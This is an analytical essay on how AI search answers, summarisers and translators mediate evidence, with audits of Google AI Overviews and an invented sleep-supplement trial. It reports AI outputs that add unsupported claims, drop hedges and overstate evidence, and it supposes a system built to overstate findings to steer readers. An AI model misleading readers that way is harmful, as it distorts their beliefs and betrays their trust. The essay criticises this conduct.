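# Standards for AI systems that summarise, search and translate evidence

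## How AI systems stand between people and evidence

A mediating system is an AI system that selects, ranks, summarises or translates information before a reader sees it. Examples include search engines that write an answer above their list of links, chatbots that look up the news, tools that shorten long reports, and machine translators. People have always relied on intermediaries such as journalists, librarians and interpreters, who also leave things out and make mistakes. A mediating system does the work in seconds on almost any subject, and usually nobody checks the text before the reader gets it.

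An output's sources are the documents it draws on or cites. A claim is one statement in the output that someone could check on its own. There are several steps between the sources and the claims. Readers do not see most of these steps, and information can be lost, added or changed at each one.

### How many people use them

The most widely seen example is probably AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google places above its search results. Pichai (2026), Google's chief executive, said in his address to developers, *I/O 2026*, that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and that AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search, had more than 1 billion. Fourteen months earlier, Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) reported more than a billion users for AI Overviews. These are Google's own counts, and the count for AI Overviews may well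 include people who scrolled past, since the overviews appear without being requested.

Estimates of how often Google shows an AI overview vary widely. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports overviews for 13.7% of 55,393 trending queries run from a US location between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Commercial tracking firms report far higher rates. Search Engine Roundtable's *About Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews* gave figures of 43% and 48%, and its later *Over 80% Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews*, from October 2026, gave figures from 62% to above 80%. Google seems to have expanded the feature, but the rate also depends on which queries are tested. Just over half of the queries in the Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery audit were about sport, where overviews were rare. About 41% were two words long, and only 3.4% of those produced an overview. Queries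 phrased as questions produced one 64.7% of the time, so the higher figures are closer to what people who type whole questions will see.

Chatbots are a much smaller channel for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people use one for news in a given week, up from 7% a year before, and that 1% call AI their main source of news. The figures come from the institute's yearly survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, though Press Gazette (2026) noted no rise in the United Kingdom or the United States. Among those who use chatbots for news, 34% ask for summaries, 33% ask how reliable a news source is, and a third give translation into their preferred language as a reason for using one.

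*Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026) reports that more than a billion people a month use Google for help with translation. They translate around a trillion words, or roughly a thousand words each.

### From a question to an answer

Most systems that answer questions from the web use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software fetches relevant documents and passes their text, with the question, to a language model, which writes the answer. A model without the fetching step writes from patterns learned in training, so the reader has no particular document to check the answer against. Outsiders have measured Google's version most closely, and it is a reasonable guide to the rest.

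Before generating an overview, Google's software determines whether a query should get one. Google says that it shows overviews where they add something to ordinary results and where it has high confidence in their quality, and that it tries to keep them away from highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics. It does not publish the thresholds. Xu and colleagues got an overview for 84.3% of queries that began with "how", 26.6% of health queries and 7.5% of political ones. This step removes nothing from the documents themselves, but someone who types a question may get a written answer while someone who looks for the same evidence with two keywords gets a list of links.

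The software may then generate a set of related queries and run them at the same time, which Google's guide for website owners calls query fan-out. In Google's example, a user types "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", and the model might also search for "best herbicides for lawns", ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. Nikola Todorovic, a director in Google's search division, described the same procedure in a podcast that Search Engine Journal covered, and said the results of these queries go into a single answer.

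So the answer depends partly on questions the reader never asked. In the lawn case this seems helpful, since it brings in a chemical-free option the reader may not have considered. But the added questions can also bias the answer. "Best herbicides for lawns" assumes that the reader wants a herbicide, and it probably brings up many pages that sell them. The reader's own wording can also bias the answer. Google acknowledges that AI Mode may respond differently to "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?".

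The next step is retrieval, in which the queries go to Google's index, its stored record of web pages, and ranking systems order the matches. A page cannot contribute, however good it is, if it is outside the index, if its owner has blocked Google from showing extracts of it, or if its site is not included in the AI features through Search Console, Google's control panel for website owners. Ranking then reduces the number of pages further. The overviews in the audit by Xu and colleagues cited a median of eight pages, with a range from one to 32. The finished answer does not show which pages were lost during retrieval, and I think this is the loss readers are least able to notice.

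Of the domains that overviews cited, 29.8% did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that Google picks sources for overviews by a separate mechanism. Fan-out could produce much the same pattern, because the results on the page respond only to the query as typed, while the overview also draws on the extra queries. Either way, a reader who checks an overview against the links below it is using a partly different set of documents from the one the overview drew on.

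The language model then writes the text a piece at a time, with each piece depending on the question, the retrieved pages and the words so far, so even a sentence that closely resembles its source is newly composed. The model condenses several pages into a few paragraphs, so it has to leave out most of their content. It can also add material that the cited pages don't contain. One overview in the audit said that an online seller called AXS had tickets for the Coachella festival, but none of the cited pages mentioned AXS. The detail may have come from the model's training or from a page that the overview did not cite. Another overview referred to the Artemis II spacecraft as orbiting the Moon, but the cited text described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

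Google says that tying the model to retrieved pages mostly prevents it from inventing information, but acknowledges that the system may misread web content or miss context. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not adequately support 11.0% of claims. Journalists in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by 22 public broadcasters, found a significant problem in almost half of the answers that four chatbots gave about the news.

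An AI system that puts a link beside a sentence is also claiming that the linked page supports that sentence. If one link follows four claims, the reader cannot tell which of them it covers. In May 2026, Google announced that it would put more links near the text they support, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search*. Even a well-placed link may no longer support the sentence if the page has changed since Google's software read it, as a weather forecast or a notice about school closures might.

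Display is the last step, and it affects how much of the answer people read. The overview sits above the ordinary results, and a long one is partly hidden behind a "Show more" button, so only people who press it see a qualification in the second half. The label identifying the text as AI-written also matters, and Search Engine Roundtable's *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026) listed its removal from some overviews among the month's changes.

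Many readers stop at the AI system's answer. In a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, cited by Xu and colleagues, AI overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 markets, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news story. That is roughly four in ten of those who used chatbots for news.

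Since January 2026, users have been able to ask a follow-up question directly from a Google AI Overview. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Now Powered By Gemini 3* explains that the context of the first answer carries over into the conversation, so a mistake in that answer can presumably carry over too.

### When there is only one source

A summariser that works on a single document skips most of these steps. The user has already chosen the source, so the system doesn't need to retrieve or rank documents. Some information may be lost before the model starts writing, for instance if the software that extracts text from the file garbles a table or drops the footnotes. Any other losses and changes happen when the model writes the summary.

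The reader of such a summary usually has the original, in a language they know, and can compare the two. They can catch an addition fairly easily by searching the document for the doubtful claim and failing to find it. An omission is much harder to catch, because they would have to read the document, which is the work they hoped to avoid. Omissions from a search answer are harder still to catch. Someone could carefully read all eight cited pages and still miss what was on a ninth page that the system never fetched or never cited.

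Unlike a summariser, a machine translator is supposed to leave nothing out. Every sentence of the original should have a counterpart, in much the same order, so anyone who reads both languages could compare them line by line. The people who need the translation generally can't do this, because they rely on it to know what the original says.

Translation changes information even when it is done well. Some languages require speakers to specify things that others leave open, so the translator has to add a detail or drop one. Machine translation has also become steadily less literal. Yao describes Google's shift from statistical methods in 2006 to neural networks in 2016, which went beyond word-for-word translation, and then to its Gemini models, which handle idiom and slang. The results read better, but mistranslations may no longer come with the clumsy phrasing that once helped readers notice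 them.

Some products make the original hard to see or hear. Google's Lens tool lays translated words over the camera image of a menu or sign, and Google's live translation plays in the user's headphones while the other person is still talking. A chatbot can also combine these jobs by finding an article in Spanish, translating it and shortening it in one pass. A reader who knows only English can open the link but cannot read the article.

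### An invented trial and its summary

In an invented trial, researchers give 120 women aged 65 to 80 with mild insomnia either a supplement or a placebo for eight weeks. The supplement group sleeps 14 minutes longer than the placebo group. The 95% interval runs from 2 to 26 minutes, which roughly means that the data are compatible with any true difference in that range. Daytime fatigue does not differ between the groups. The supplement's maker paid for the trial. The authors write that the supplement "may improve sleep".

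An AI system turns this into one line: "The supplement improves sleep." The differences are these.

| Invented study report | AI summary |
|---|---|
| 120 women aged 65 to 80 with mild insomnia | No mention of who took part |
| Eight weeks of use | No period |
| Comparison with a placebo | No comparison |
| 14 minutes longer, 95% interval 2 to 26 | No amount and no interval |
| A result about length of sleep | "Sleep" in general |
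| No difference in daytime fatigue | No mention |
| The maker paid for the trial | No mention |
| "May improve" | "Improves" |
| The authors' conclusion from one trial | A general statement with no author |

The summary is very close to the report's own conclusion, but it drops "may", a hedge that made the claim sound less certain. Neither gives the ages, minutes or funding, but the report includes them a few lines away from its conclusion.

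Any of the systems described above could have produced the line. A summariser may have received the full report and left out the fatigue result. A search system may have fetched only a news item that quoted the conclusion, so the model never received the fatigue result. If the report was written in Japanese, the "may" could have been lost in translation, before the text was shortened. A reader who sees only the four words on the screen cannot tell which of these happened.

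## What a summary, search answer or translation owes its reader

A critic could judge the line "The supplement improves sleep" by three standards: truth, fidelity to the source, and whether it gives reasons. The line may be false, because one trial of 120 women cannot establish so general a claim. It leaves out the report's "may", and it gives readers nothing to judge it by. An output can meet some of these standards and fail others, and a system sometimes has to choose between them.

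### Truth

The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed judging practices such as court procedure and news reporting by how far they lead people to true beliefs, a view he called veritism. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) instead propose a standard for the statements themselves, which is that what an AI system states should be true. They prefer this to a ban on harmful falsehoods, which would require tracing the effects of each statement, when many people never find out that a falsehood misled them. They also prefer it to an honesty standard, which would require a system to state only what it believes. It is hard to establish what a language model believes, if anything, and a system rewarded for stating a falsehood could pass an honesty test by coming to believe it.

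Because nobody knows everything that is true, Evans and colleagues set a practical standard that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that a current AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. Whether a statement is negligent depends on the information the system had and on what AI can understand at the time. A statement that is more likely true than false can still fail the standard if its wording suggests far more confidence than is warranted.

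If the model received the full report, the supplement line probably fails this test, because the report puts the chance that the supplement works at under a half (on the figures used below). If the model received only a news item that repeated the conclusion, Evans and colleagues would probably not call the falsehood negligent, because they excuse errors that come from misleading sources. That seems fair to a tool that summarises whatever the user gives it, but it is too lenient on a search system, which chose the news item itself.

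Truth is a harder standard to apply when the source is wrong. Suppose a historian asks for a summary of a 1920s pamphlet that recommends radium water for tiredness. If the system replaces the advice with a warning, its text is true but doesn't tell the historian what the pamphlet says. Attribution solves the problem here, since "The pamphlet recommends radium water" is true. But it also creates a loophole, because a system could pass on almost any falsehood by adding "according to one website".

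The standard also permits silence. A summary that listed only the favourable results of the sleep trial would contain no false statement.

### What a true sentence implies

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how a true sentence can mislead. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, which means that the speaker gives as much information as the purpose needs, has evidence for it, keeps to what is relevant and puts it clearly. They use these assumptions to infer things the speaker didn't state, which Grice called implicatures. If a colleague tells you that some of the tests passed, you infer that others failed, because a cooperative person who knew that all had passed would have said so. The inference is not part of the sentence's meaning, since your colleague could add "in fact, all of them did" without contradiction.

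"Women who took the supplement slept longer" is true of the invented trial, but readers will assume that the difference is large enough to matter and that the trial found nothing disappointing on the same question. Adding "by 14 minutes, but were no less tired during the day" prevents both assumptions. Readers make them because they read the text as if a cooperative person had written it, even if the software intends nothing.

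Tone has the same effect. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) applies Grice's account to how strongly a writer states a claim. It compares a sentence reporting that some studies suggest sleep deprivation may impair one kind of memory with one that begins "Without question" and extends the damage to every domain of thought. The forcefulness of the second sentence misleads readers about how much evidence there is.

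He also compared 75 essays by experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by language models. Rhetorical force exceeded markers of evidence by a wider margin in the models' essays than in either human group's. The models' essays also contained about twice as many expressions of hesitancy that did not identify what was uncertain. The prompts may explain some of both patterns, because they told the models to take a clear position and engage honestly with uncertainty. The findings also may not apply to summaries, since the study compared essays. Even so, counting hedges looks like a poor way to check a summary, because a summary can contain many hedges and still overstate its evidence.

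Evans and colleagues want AI systems to avoid misleading people with true statements, but they count this as part of "broad truthfulness", which they consider too vague to enforce at first. As a partial remedy, they suggest asking a truthful system whether a trusted third party would judge its earlier statement misleading. This could work well, but only for readers suspicious enough to ask.

### Careless speech and a duty of truth

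Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, bring omission and tone into the standard itself. They define careless speech as text that a model generates in answer to a factual prompt, that an average user would reasonably take as truthful, and that has at least one of these faults:

- it contains errors or inventions
- it relies on sources from a single viewpoint
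- it leaves out context that readers need to interpret it
- it gives no sign of uncertainty
- it gives no references
- its references do not come from the texts they name
- it summarises the texts it cites inaccurately

The supplement line is careless on several of these counts, even if the supplement works.

Wachter and colleagues argue that subtle errors and oversimplifications are a greater danger than obvious inventions, because they can get past experts as well as laypeople and accumulate as people repeat them and developers train new models on text that contains them. Existing law mostly deals with more clear-cut harms such as defamation, and the few duties to tell the truth in EU law tend to apply to particular sectors or professions. Wachter and colleagues therefore propose a legal duty on companies that provide language models to minimise careless speech, drawing partly on a German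 ruling about Google's autocomplete. They blame the companies because a model cannot care about anything, and its carelessness follows from how people designed it. According to the University of Oxford (2024), the proposal would mean being open about training data and the limits of models, and building fact-checking and confidence scores into outputs.

This account suits summaries better than a bare ban on falsehood, but it is very broad, because every summary leaves out context and a single fault is enough for an output to count as careless. Wachter and colleagues accept that observers can reasonably disagree about whether an output is careless, which would make the duty hard to enforce without an agreed threshold. Part of their technical diagnosis is also out of date. They describe models that rely mostly on how often a statement appears in training data, but many search systems now retrieve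 pages and link to them, so the faults concerning references and inaccurate summaries have become more important.

Researchers also disagree about who would decide what is true. Wachter calls for "public governance of truth in LLMs". Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture any official arbiter and use it for censorship or propaganda, or that its rulings could become dogma. They would limit rules to egregious untruths and let AI systems propose unconventional theories. A regulator could avoid much of this problem by testing whether outputs match their sources, which doesn't require deciding whether the sources are right.

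### Fidelity to the source

Fidelity requires an output to convey what its source conveys, including any errors. A checker can compare the supplement line with the report without having an opinion about insomnia. Fidelity is also the natural standard for translation.

Faithful translation is hardest to defend when the source contains a dangerous mistake. Suppose a Spanish medicine leaflet tells parents to give a child 10 ml, but its dosing table gives 1 ml. A faithful translation repeats the 10. A system that aims only to state the truth might silently change it to 1, but it could be wrong about which figure is the misprint, and parents would not know there was a discrepancy to ask a pharmacist about. The better course is to translate the leaflet as printed and add a note, visibly separate from the translation, that the table gives a different dose. Such notes take up space and some will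 be false alarms, but a parent who sees one can check the dose.

Fidelity gives less guidance when there are many sources. A search answer could reproduce eight pages perfectly and still mislead people because of which eight the software chose. Even with one source, if the conclusion is stronger than the findings, a summary faithful only to the conclusion repeats the exaggeration.

### Reasons

A reader can hold a true belief that matches a source and still be unable to defend or revise it. The reasons standard therefore requires that readers be able to base a belief on the evidence and drop it if the evidence fails. Suppose the journal retracts the sleep trial a year later. Someone who read "In one trial of 120 older women, which the maker paid for, the supplement added 14 minutes of sleep" can connect the retraction to their belief, but someone who read only "The supplement improves sleep"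 will probably go on believing it.

Nobody can check everything themselves, and the standard does not require readers to do so. Levy (2017) points out in *Nudges in a post-truth world* that people have always depended on specialists, from canoe makers to accountants, and use cues to competence and goodwill to decide whom to believe. Readers of an AI answer can use the same cues only if they know whose word they are taking.

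Philosophers began asking what this means for search engines well before AI systems wrote the answers. *Evaluating Google as an Epistemic Tool* (Institute of Network Cultures, 2012) describes an article in which Simpson argues that a search engine acts as a surrogate expert, standing in for a knowledgeable person who would point you to the right material. Personalised results are a problem on this view, and *Mandevillian intelligence* reports Simpson's argument that they worsen confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that agrees with what one already thinks. It also reports Miller and Record's claim that personalised results weaken the justification for people's beliefs, because the results are often biased and incomplete and their ranking isn't tied to reliability or truth. On that argument, reading only accurate pages may not be enough, because the reader doesn't know what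 the software filtered out.

Some philosophers compare a search ranking to testimony. A ranked list of links about the climate is not itself a claim about the climate, but many people read only the top link or two and then report that "Google told me". They treat the order as a recommendation, and it is unclear whether a high rank means the page is recommended as true or only as relevant.

An AI-written answer removes most of this ambiguity because it consists of statements. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people who base beliefs and decisions on AI outputs are already treating them as testimony, so they cannot consistently exempt those outputs from the norms that govern assertions. One could reply that people also rely on barometers, which assert nothing. The disagreement matters less here than it may seem, because the company that builds and displays the system owes the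 duties either way.

The change also makes it harder for readers to judge the evidence for themselves. According to *Position* (2026), lists of results encouraged readers to compare sources and competing views, whereas a generated answer compares them for the reader. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that people are left to accept or reject a finished answer whole, so they judge it by how plausible it sounds instead of how well it is justified.

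Readers need what *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) calls epistemic access, the practical ability to inspect, interpret and contest the basis of an output. The ability must be practical, so a link to a page in a language the reader doesn't know is not enough.

The reasons standard allows an urgent instruction to come first, with its source below it for later. A parent whose child has swallowed an unknown mushroom needs to hear "Call the poison centre now" before any discussion of evidence. People who will not respond to evidence at all pose a more serious difficulty for the standard than urgent questions do.

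### Steering readers for their own good

Epistemic paternalism means controlling what information people get, without consulting them, to make their beliefs more accurate. Goldman discussed courts, which keep some evidence from jurors who might give it too much weight. An AI system might do something similar by leaving a very rare side effect out of a vaccine summary because its designers expect readers to overreact. If the designers are right, readers may end up with more accurate beliefs about the vaccine's overall safety, and a veritist will find it hard to object. The reasons standard provides a clear objection, because readers who later hear about the side effect will discover that their confidence depended on not knowing about it, and they will have grounds to distrust every other summary from the system.

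A designer could also try to change how people think. A nudge changes the setting in which people choose without removing any options, for instance by making a savings plan the default. Grundmann points out in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging* that the same technique could lead people who ignore evidence to true beliefs. The usual objection is that nudges bypass deliberation and so fail to treat people as rational agents.

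Levy replies that some nudges make people respond better to evidence. He cites a study in which corrections of myths about President Obama's policies worked on conservatives when a conservative think tank made them and a conservative outlet reported them. In another, corrections from Republicans worked on both sides. Levy argues that choosing such a source appeals to people's reasoning, because it is sensible to give extra weight to a source that speaks against its own interest. The same defence can apply to order and framing. If people treat the first item as an implicit recommendation, they are following advice, which is often reasonable.

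Geoff Keeling objected that this does not show that such nudges respect autonomy. Replying in *Nudges to reason* (2017), Levy concedes at most that they may threaten autonomy when used in certain ways. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (2023), Parmer accepts that a nudged person can reason well but sees a danger in that, because designers can count on good reasoning to lead people towards the designers' own ends. If everyone reasonably trusts the first item in a list, whoever controls the list's order has a great deal of power.

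*When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* reports that the debate has moved towards permitting nudges that are easy to resist, transparent and rational. Transparency alone does not seem to be enough to make a nudge permissible. According to *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*, disclosed nudges work about as well as hidden ones, and they may still rely on features that people would not consider good reasons.

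A mediating system cannot entirely avoid steering its readers, because it has to put something first and leave most things out. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* makes this point about search engines, which always filter, order and customise results. Designers can choose arrangements that bring readers' responses closer to the strength of the evidence, such as putting the maker's funding of a trial beside its result. To do this, they need some measure of how strong the evidence is.

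### How far the evidence should move a reader

The warranted belief change is the change in belief that the underlying evidence justifies, as opposed to the change that an output causes. Bayes' rule gives its size:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds represent what a reader believed before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds represent what they should believe after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A probability of p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p).

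Suppose a reader thinks there is a 0.30 probability that the supplement works. Their prior odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Suppose also that the full report has a likelihood ratio of 2, meaning such a report is twice as probable if the supplement works as if it does not. The posterior odds are then about 0.86, which is a probability of 0.46. The one-line summary sounds like settled knowledge, so the reader may respond as if the ratio were 10. Their odds would then rise to about 4.3, which is a probability of 0.81. That is a rise of 51 percentage points, when the report justified a rise of only 16.

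The ratio of 2 is an assumption, but a ratio can be that low even when a trial finds a difference, for two reasons. First, "works" covers many sizes of gain. Taken alone, the 14 minutes and the interval favour a true gain of exactly 14 minutes over no gain by roughly 14 to 1, but no other size fits the figures as well, so the ratio for "works" is lower. Second, a maker that pays for trials may publish mainly the favourable ones, which would lower the ratio further by making a favourable report fairly likely even if the supplement does nothing. The summary left out the funding, which would have alerted readers to this second possibility.

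The likelihood ratio does not depend on where the reader starts. A sceptic who begins at 0.05 should rise to about 0.10 after reading the full report, while the exaggerated reading would take them to 0.34. The sceptic and the first reader will still disagree after an accurate summary, and the system doesn't need to decide which of them is right. It does need to judge roughly how strong the evidence is, which experts can also disagree about. For most texts nobody can give a defensible number. The comparison is still useful because a good summary should change readers' minds about as much as the full report would.

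But getting readers to the right number is not enough. Suppose designers know that some people discount everything an AI system tells them, so they have it overstate the trial's evidence until those people arrive at 0.46. These readers have the warranted degree of belief, but only because they were tricked, and they would have good reason to abandon it if they found out. Readers who don't discount the text end up far too confident.

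### Loss and distortion

A result in information theory called the data processing inequality sets a limit on what a summary can contain. Write H for the hypothesis that the supplement works, R for the report and S for the summary. If S depends on H only through R, then

I(H; S) ≤ I(H; R)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another on average. A summary made from the report alone can lose information about the supplement but cannot add any, whatever its wording or tone. The condition matters, because a model may also draw on other trials or on its training. The output can then contain more information about the supplement than the report does, but it is no longer a summary of the report alone, and readers need to know where the rest came from.

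A summary can lose information without misleading anyone. Suppose trials like this one produce three kinds of report, with the invented probabilities below. The last row shows what happens if a system writes "The supplement improves sleep" for both kinds of favourable report.

| What the reader receives | Probability if it works | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Warranted belief, starting from 0.30 |
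|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly favourable report | 0.30 | 0.03 | 10 | 0.81 |
| Weakly favourable report | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.46 |
| Unfavourable report | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| "The supplement improves sleep" | 0.70 | 0.23 | 3.0 | 0.57 |

Readers of the line cannot tell a strong report from a weak one, so the average information about the supplement falls from 0.17 to 0.14 bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Readers who know how the system writes can allow for this loss. They should apply a ratio of 3.0, which gives a probability of 0.57 that the supplement works. It will work in 57% of the cases where they see the line, so their confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the claim is true.

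Distortion occurs when readers give the words more or less weight than the evidence supports. A reader who takes the line to mean a strongly favourable report arrives at a probability of 0.81, which is too high on average across the cases in which the system writes that line. Both readers see the same words and lose the same information. But most people have no way of learning how a system writes, so a designer should expect this overconfident reading and choose the wording accordingly.

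"One small trial found a modest gain in sleep" leaves out the ages and the interval, but would probably mislead few people about the strength of the evidence. An omission distorts the evidence when readers fill the gap wrongly, and Grice's account helps to predict when they will. If a summary does not mention fatigue, people tend to assume that the trial found no problem with it. The system can restore the missing fact or indicate that something has been left out. Rewriting the summary cannot recover the detail without returning to the report, which is one reason readers need access to the source.

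### The checks that follow

When the standards conflict, it is usually best to convey the source as it stands, add any correction as a visibly separate note, and show where both came from. For anyone building or judging a mediating system, this leads to the following checks.

| Check | What to ask | In the sleep trial |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Do the chosen documents fairly represent the available evidence? | Look for other trials, especially ones the maker did not pay for |
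| Support | Does the source give good reason to accept each claim as worded? | One trial does not support a general "improves sleep" |
| Scope and certainty | Does the claim keep the source's people, conditions, times and hedges? | Women aged 65 to 80 with mild insomnia, eight weeks, "may" |
| Emphasis | Could the wording, order or omissions lead readers to a false conclusion? | Mention that daytime fatigue did not differ |
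| Traceability | Can readers find, understand and challenge the evidence? | Link to the report, with a translation if they need one |
| Effect | Do readers change their minds about as much as the evidence justifies? | From 0.30 to about 0.46, not to 0.81 |

A checker can apply most of these standards by comparing the output with documents. Checking the output's effect on readers takes experiments, because people may misread even an accurate, well-sourced text.

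## Choosing the sources and reporting their disagreement

If a search system answers a question about a sleep supplement from the maker's press release and three news items that copy it, careful wording will not make the answer reliable. The system has to decide whether to answer, which pages to use, how much weight to give each, and what to write when they disagree.

### Whether to answer

The audit by Xu and colleagues examined when Google answers a search with an overview. Each day for 40 days, they collected the trending queries that Google publishes for the United States, in 19 topic categories. Their software typed each query into Google from a server in Northern Virginia, using a fresh browser so that earlier searches could not affect the results. When an overview appeared, the software opened it in full and saved its text, its citations and the ordinary links on the same page.

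Google's overviews appeared for 13.7% of queries overall, 64.7% of questions and 9.5% of all other queries. By topic, the rate ranged from 3.5% for beauty and fashion to 46.1% for hobbies and leisure. On 2 April, the day of the Artemis II launch, the overall rate reached 32.1%. This seems to conflict with Google's statement that it holds overviews back on rapidly evolving topics, but many of the queries may have been about settled matters, such as who was on board.

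Google's choices can also change greatly with little notice. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same English queries in 2024 and 2025. The share of Covid queries that produced an overview rose from 1% to 66%. They connect the rise to an order by President Trump in January 2025 that ended federal efforts against online misinformation. Their evidence for this link is weak, because they took snapshots many months apart and only 74 of their queries were about Covid. Whatever caused the rise, it is a problem that only half of the overviews on Covid showed references, compared with 92% on other subjects.

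A system should decline to give a definite answer when its sources can't settle the question. The language model may not do this unprompted. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as an invented person's date of birth. Nothing in the tables showed which was right, and the models could choose "Can't be answered". Most usually picked an answer from the tables anyway. The average probability of declining was 0.2% for some models and 59.4% for another. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may decline more readily, but a builder should still include unanswerable questions in any test.

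### Which pages to admit

Xu and colleagues judged Google's sources using PC1, a measure that combines several sets of expert and crowd ratings of news sites into one number between 0 and 1. Reuters scores 1.000, the New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The domains cited in overviews had a mean score of 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the ordinary links on the same first pages.

Much of this lead probably comes from social media. Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar platforms supplied 49.9% of the first-page links but only 14.2% of the overviews' citations. The overviews' sources were more credible than the page as a whole, but slightly less credible than the links a reader would probably open first. When Xu and colleagues compared sources query by query, the first link had an average credibility score of 0.777 and the overview's sources 0.740. For the first three links, the averages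 were 0.753 and 0.736.

The 29.8% of cited domains that did not appear on the first page were no worse than the others, with a mean score of 0.757 against 0.724, and few were social platforms. Another research team found even less overlap between cited sources and search results. According to TechSpot's *Researchers find AI search pulls from the internet's fringes*, more than half of the sources in the team's sample of overviews were outside Google's top ten results, and 40% were outside the top 100. The Decoder's *AI chatbots use different sources than Google search* adds that the gap was widest for product and science queries, while about 55% of the links on political topics came from the top ten. Xu and colleagues counted a domain as present if any of its pages appeared on the first page, which may partly explain their lower figure.

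The sources also change from day to day. When the same query produced an overview on two successive occasions, the two overviews cited exactly the same set of pages only 0.24% of the time. On average, about 16% of all the pages cited in either overview appeared in both. Trending queries are often about news, so some turnover is desirable, but a tester who checks an answer only once learns little about what other readers will get.

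A domain score is a rough guide at best. PC1 covers about 60% of the overviews' citations and leaves out sites such as nfl.com, an obvious source for questions about American football. Because it rates outlets rather than pages, a respected newspaper keeps its high score even for an article that reprints a press release. Good sources also don't guarantee a good answer. Montgomery, one of the auditors, told WashU (2026), his university's news service, that readers need to check what they are told even when the citations look trustworthy.

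### Why two audits disagree about credibility

Aral and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, finding that overviews cited fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones than traditional search results did. The later audit used different queries and different scoring.

Aral and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website that assesses news outlets. They combined its medium and low credibility ratings into one "low" category, so a site with an uneven record counted the same as a site that promotes conspiracy theories. PC1 scores show how far apart such sites are. In a hypothetical example, one answer cites two sites that score 1.0 and 0.3, and another cites two that each score 0.7. The second answer ranks higher by mean score (0.70 against 0.65), but if "high" starts at 0.8, the first ranks higher by its share of high-credibility sources (half against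 none).

The choice of rating body alone does not seem to explain the disagreement. Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison with MBFC's graded ratings of factual reporting, and the overviews still scored higher, at 0.696 against 0.590. Coverage may matter more, since MBFC had ratings for only 18.7% of the overview citations and 20.8% of the ordinary links in the earlier study. A small change in which sites have ratings could alter the result.

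The two studies also used very different queries. About two-thirds of Aral and colleagues' queries were questions, mostly from existing research collections, and the team ran the queries as if from 243 countries. Xu and colleagues used trending queries from one US location in spring 2026. More than half concerned sport, and fewer than 8% were questions. Searches about a match or a celebrity bring up many social media posts, which makes the ordinary results easy to improve on.

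A check by Xu and colleagues supports this explanation. When they recalculated the PC1 scores using only links that a different rating list also covered, the first-page average rose to 0.827 and the overviews' lead shrank to 0.008. The restricted sample probably excludes most social media, so the lead seems to depend heavily on what else is on the page. Google may also have improved its selection between the studies. Each result could be correct for its own queries and dates, and neither shows that the sources are good enough for a medical question.

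The evidence on large sites is mixed too. Aral and colleagues found that overviews linked to the 1,000 most visited sites more often than ordinary results did. But The Decoder reports that about a third of the domains in overviews were in that group, compared with 38% for ordinary search. The studies used different queries and popularity lists.

### Queries that bring back one side

The reader's wording affects which pages a system finds. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, asked 768 people for their views on subjects such as caffeine, crime and nuclear energy, and then asked what they would type into Google. Depending on the subject, 9% to 34% of the queries leaned to one side. People's queries tended to lean towards what they already believed, although the correlations were modest, from 0.13 to 0.24.

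Few people seem to word their queries deliberately to confirm their beliefs. In a second study, participants chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. The correlation was 0.34, yet only 8% said they had worded the query for that purpose.

Leung and Urminsky then randomly assigned other people to search for phrases such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". On all six subjects, opinions afterwards differed in the direction of the assigned query, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. In a follow-up on caffeine, they showed everyone the same results and varied only the query that people were told had produced them. Opinions did not differ, which suggests that the search results caused the earlier differences, rather than the wording of the query alone.

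ChatGPT 3.5 had a similar influence. Its answers to opposite queries left people's views on gas prices, crime and nuclear energy about half a standard deviation apart, even though the answers acknowledged the other side. That model is old, but the finding suggests that one sentence about the opposing view is not proof of balance.

Asking people to allow for their narrow searches helped only a little. Broader results, from a search engine and a chatbot that the researchers built, did more to change people's minds. But in Biz New Orleans' *Tulane study reveals online searches reinforce bias*, Leung said that researchers still need to learn when broader results would expose people to more inaccurate content. A sensible design would broaden the search first and then apply the same standard of evidence to every page it finds.

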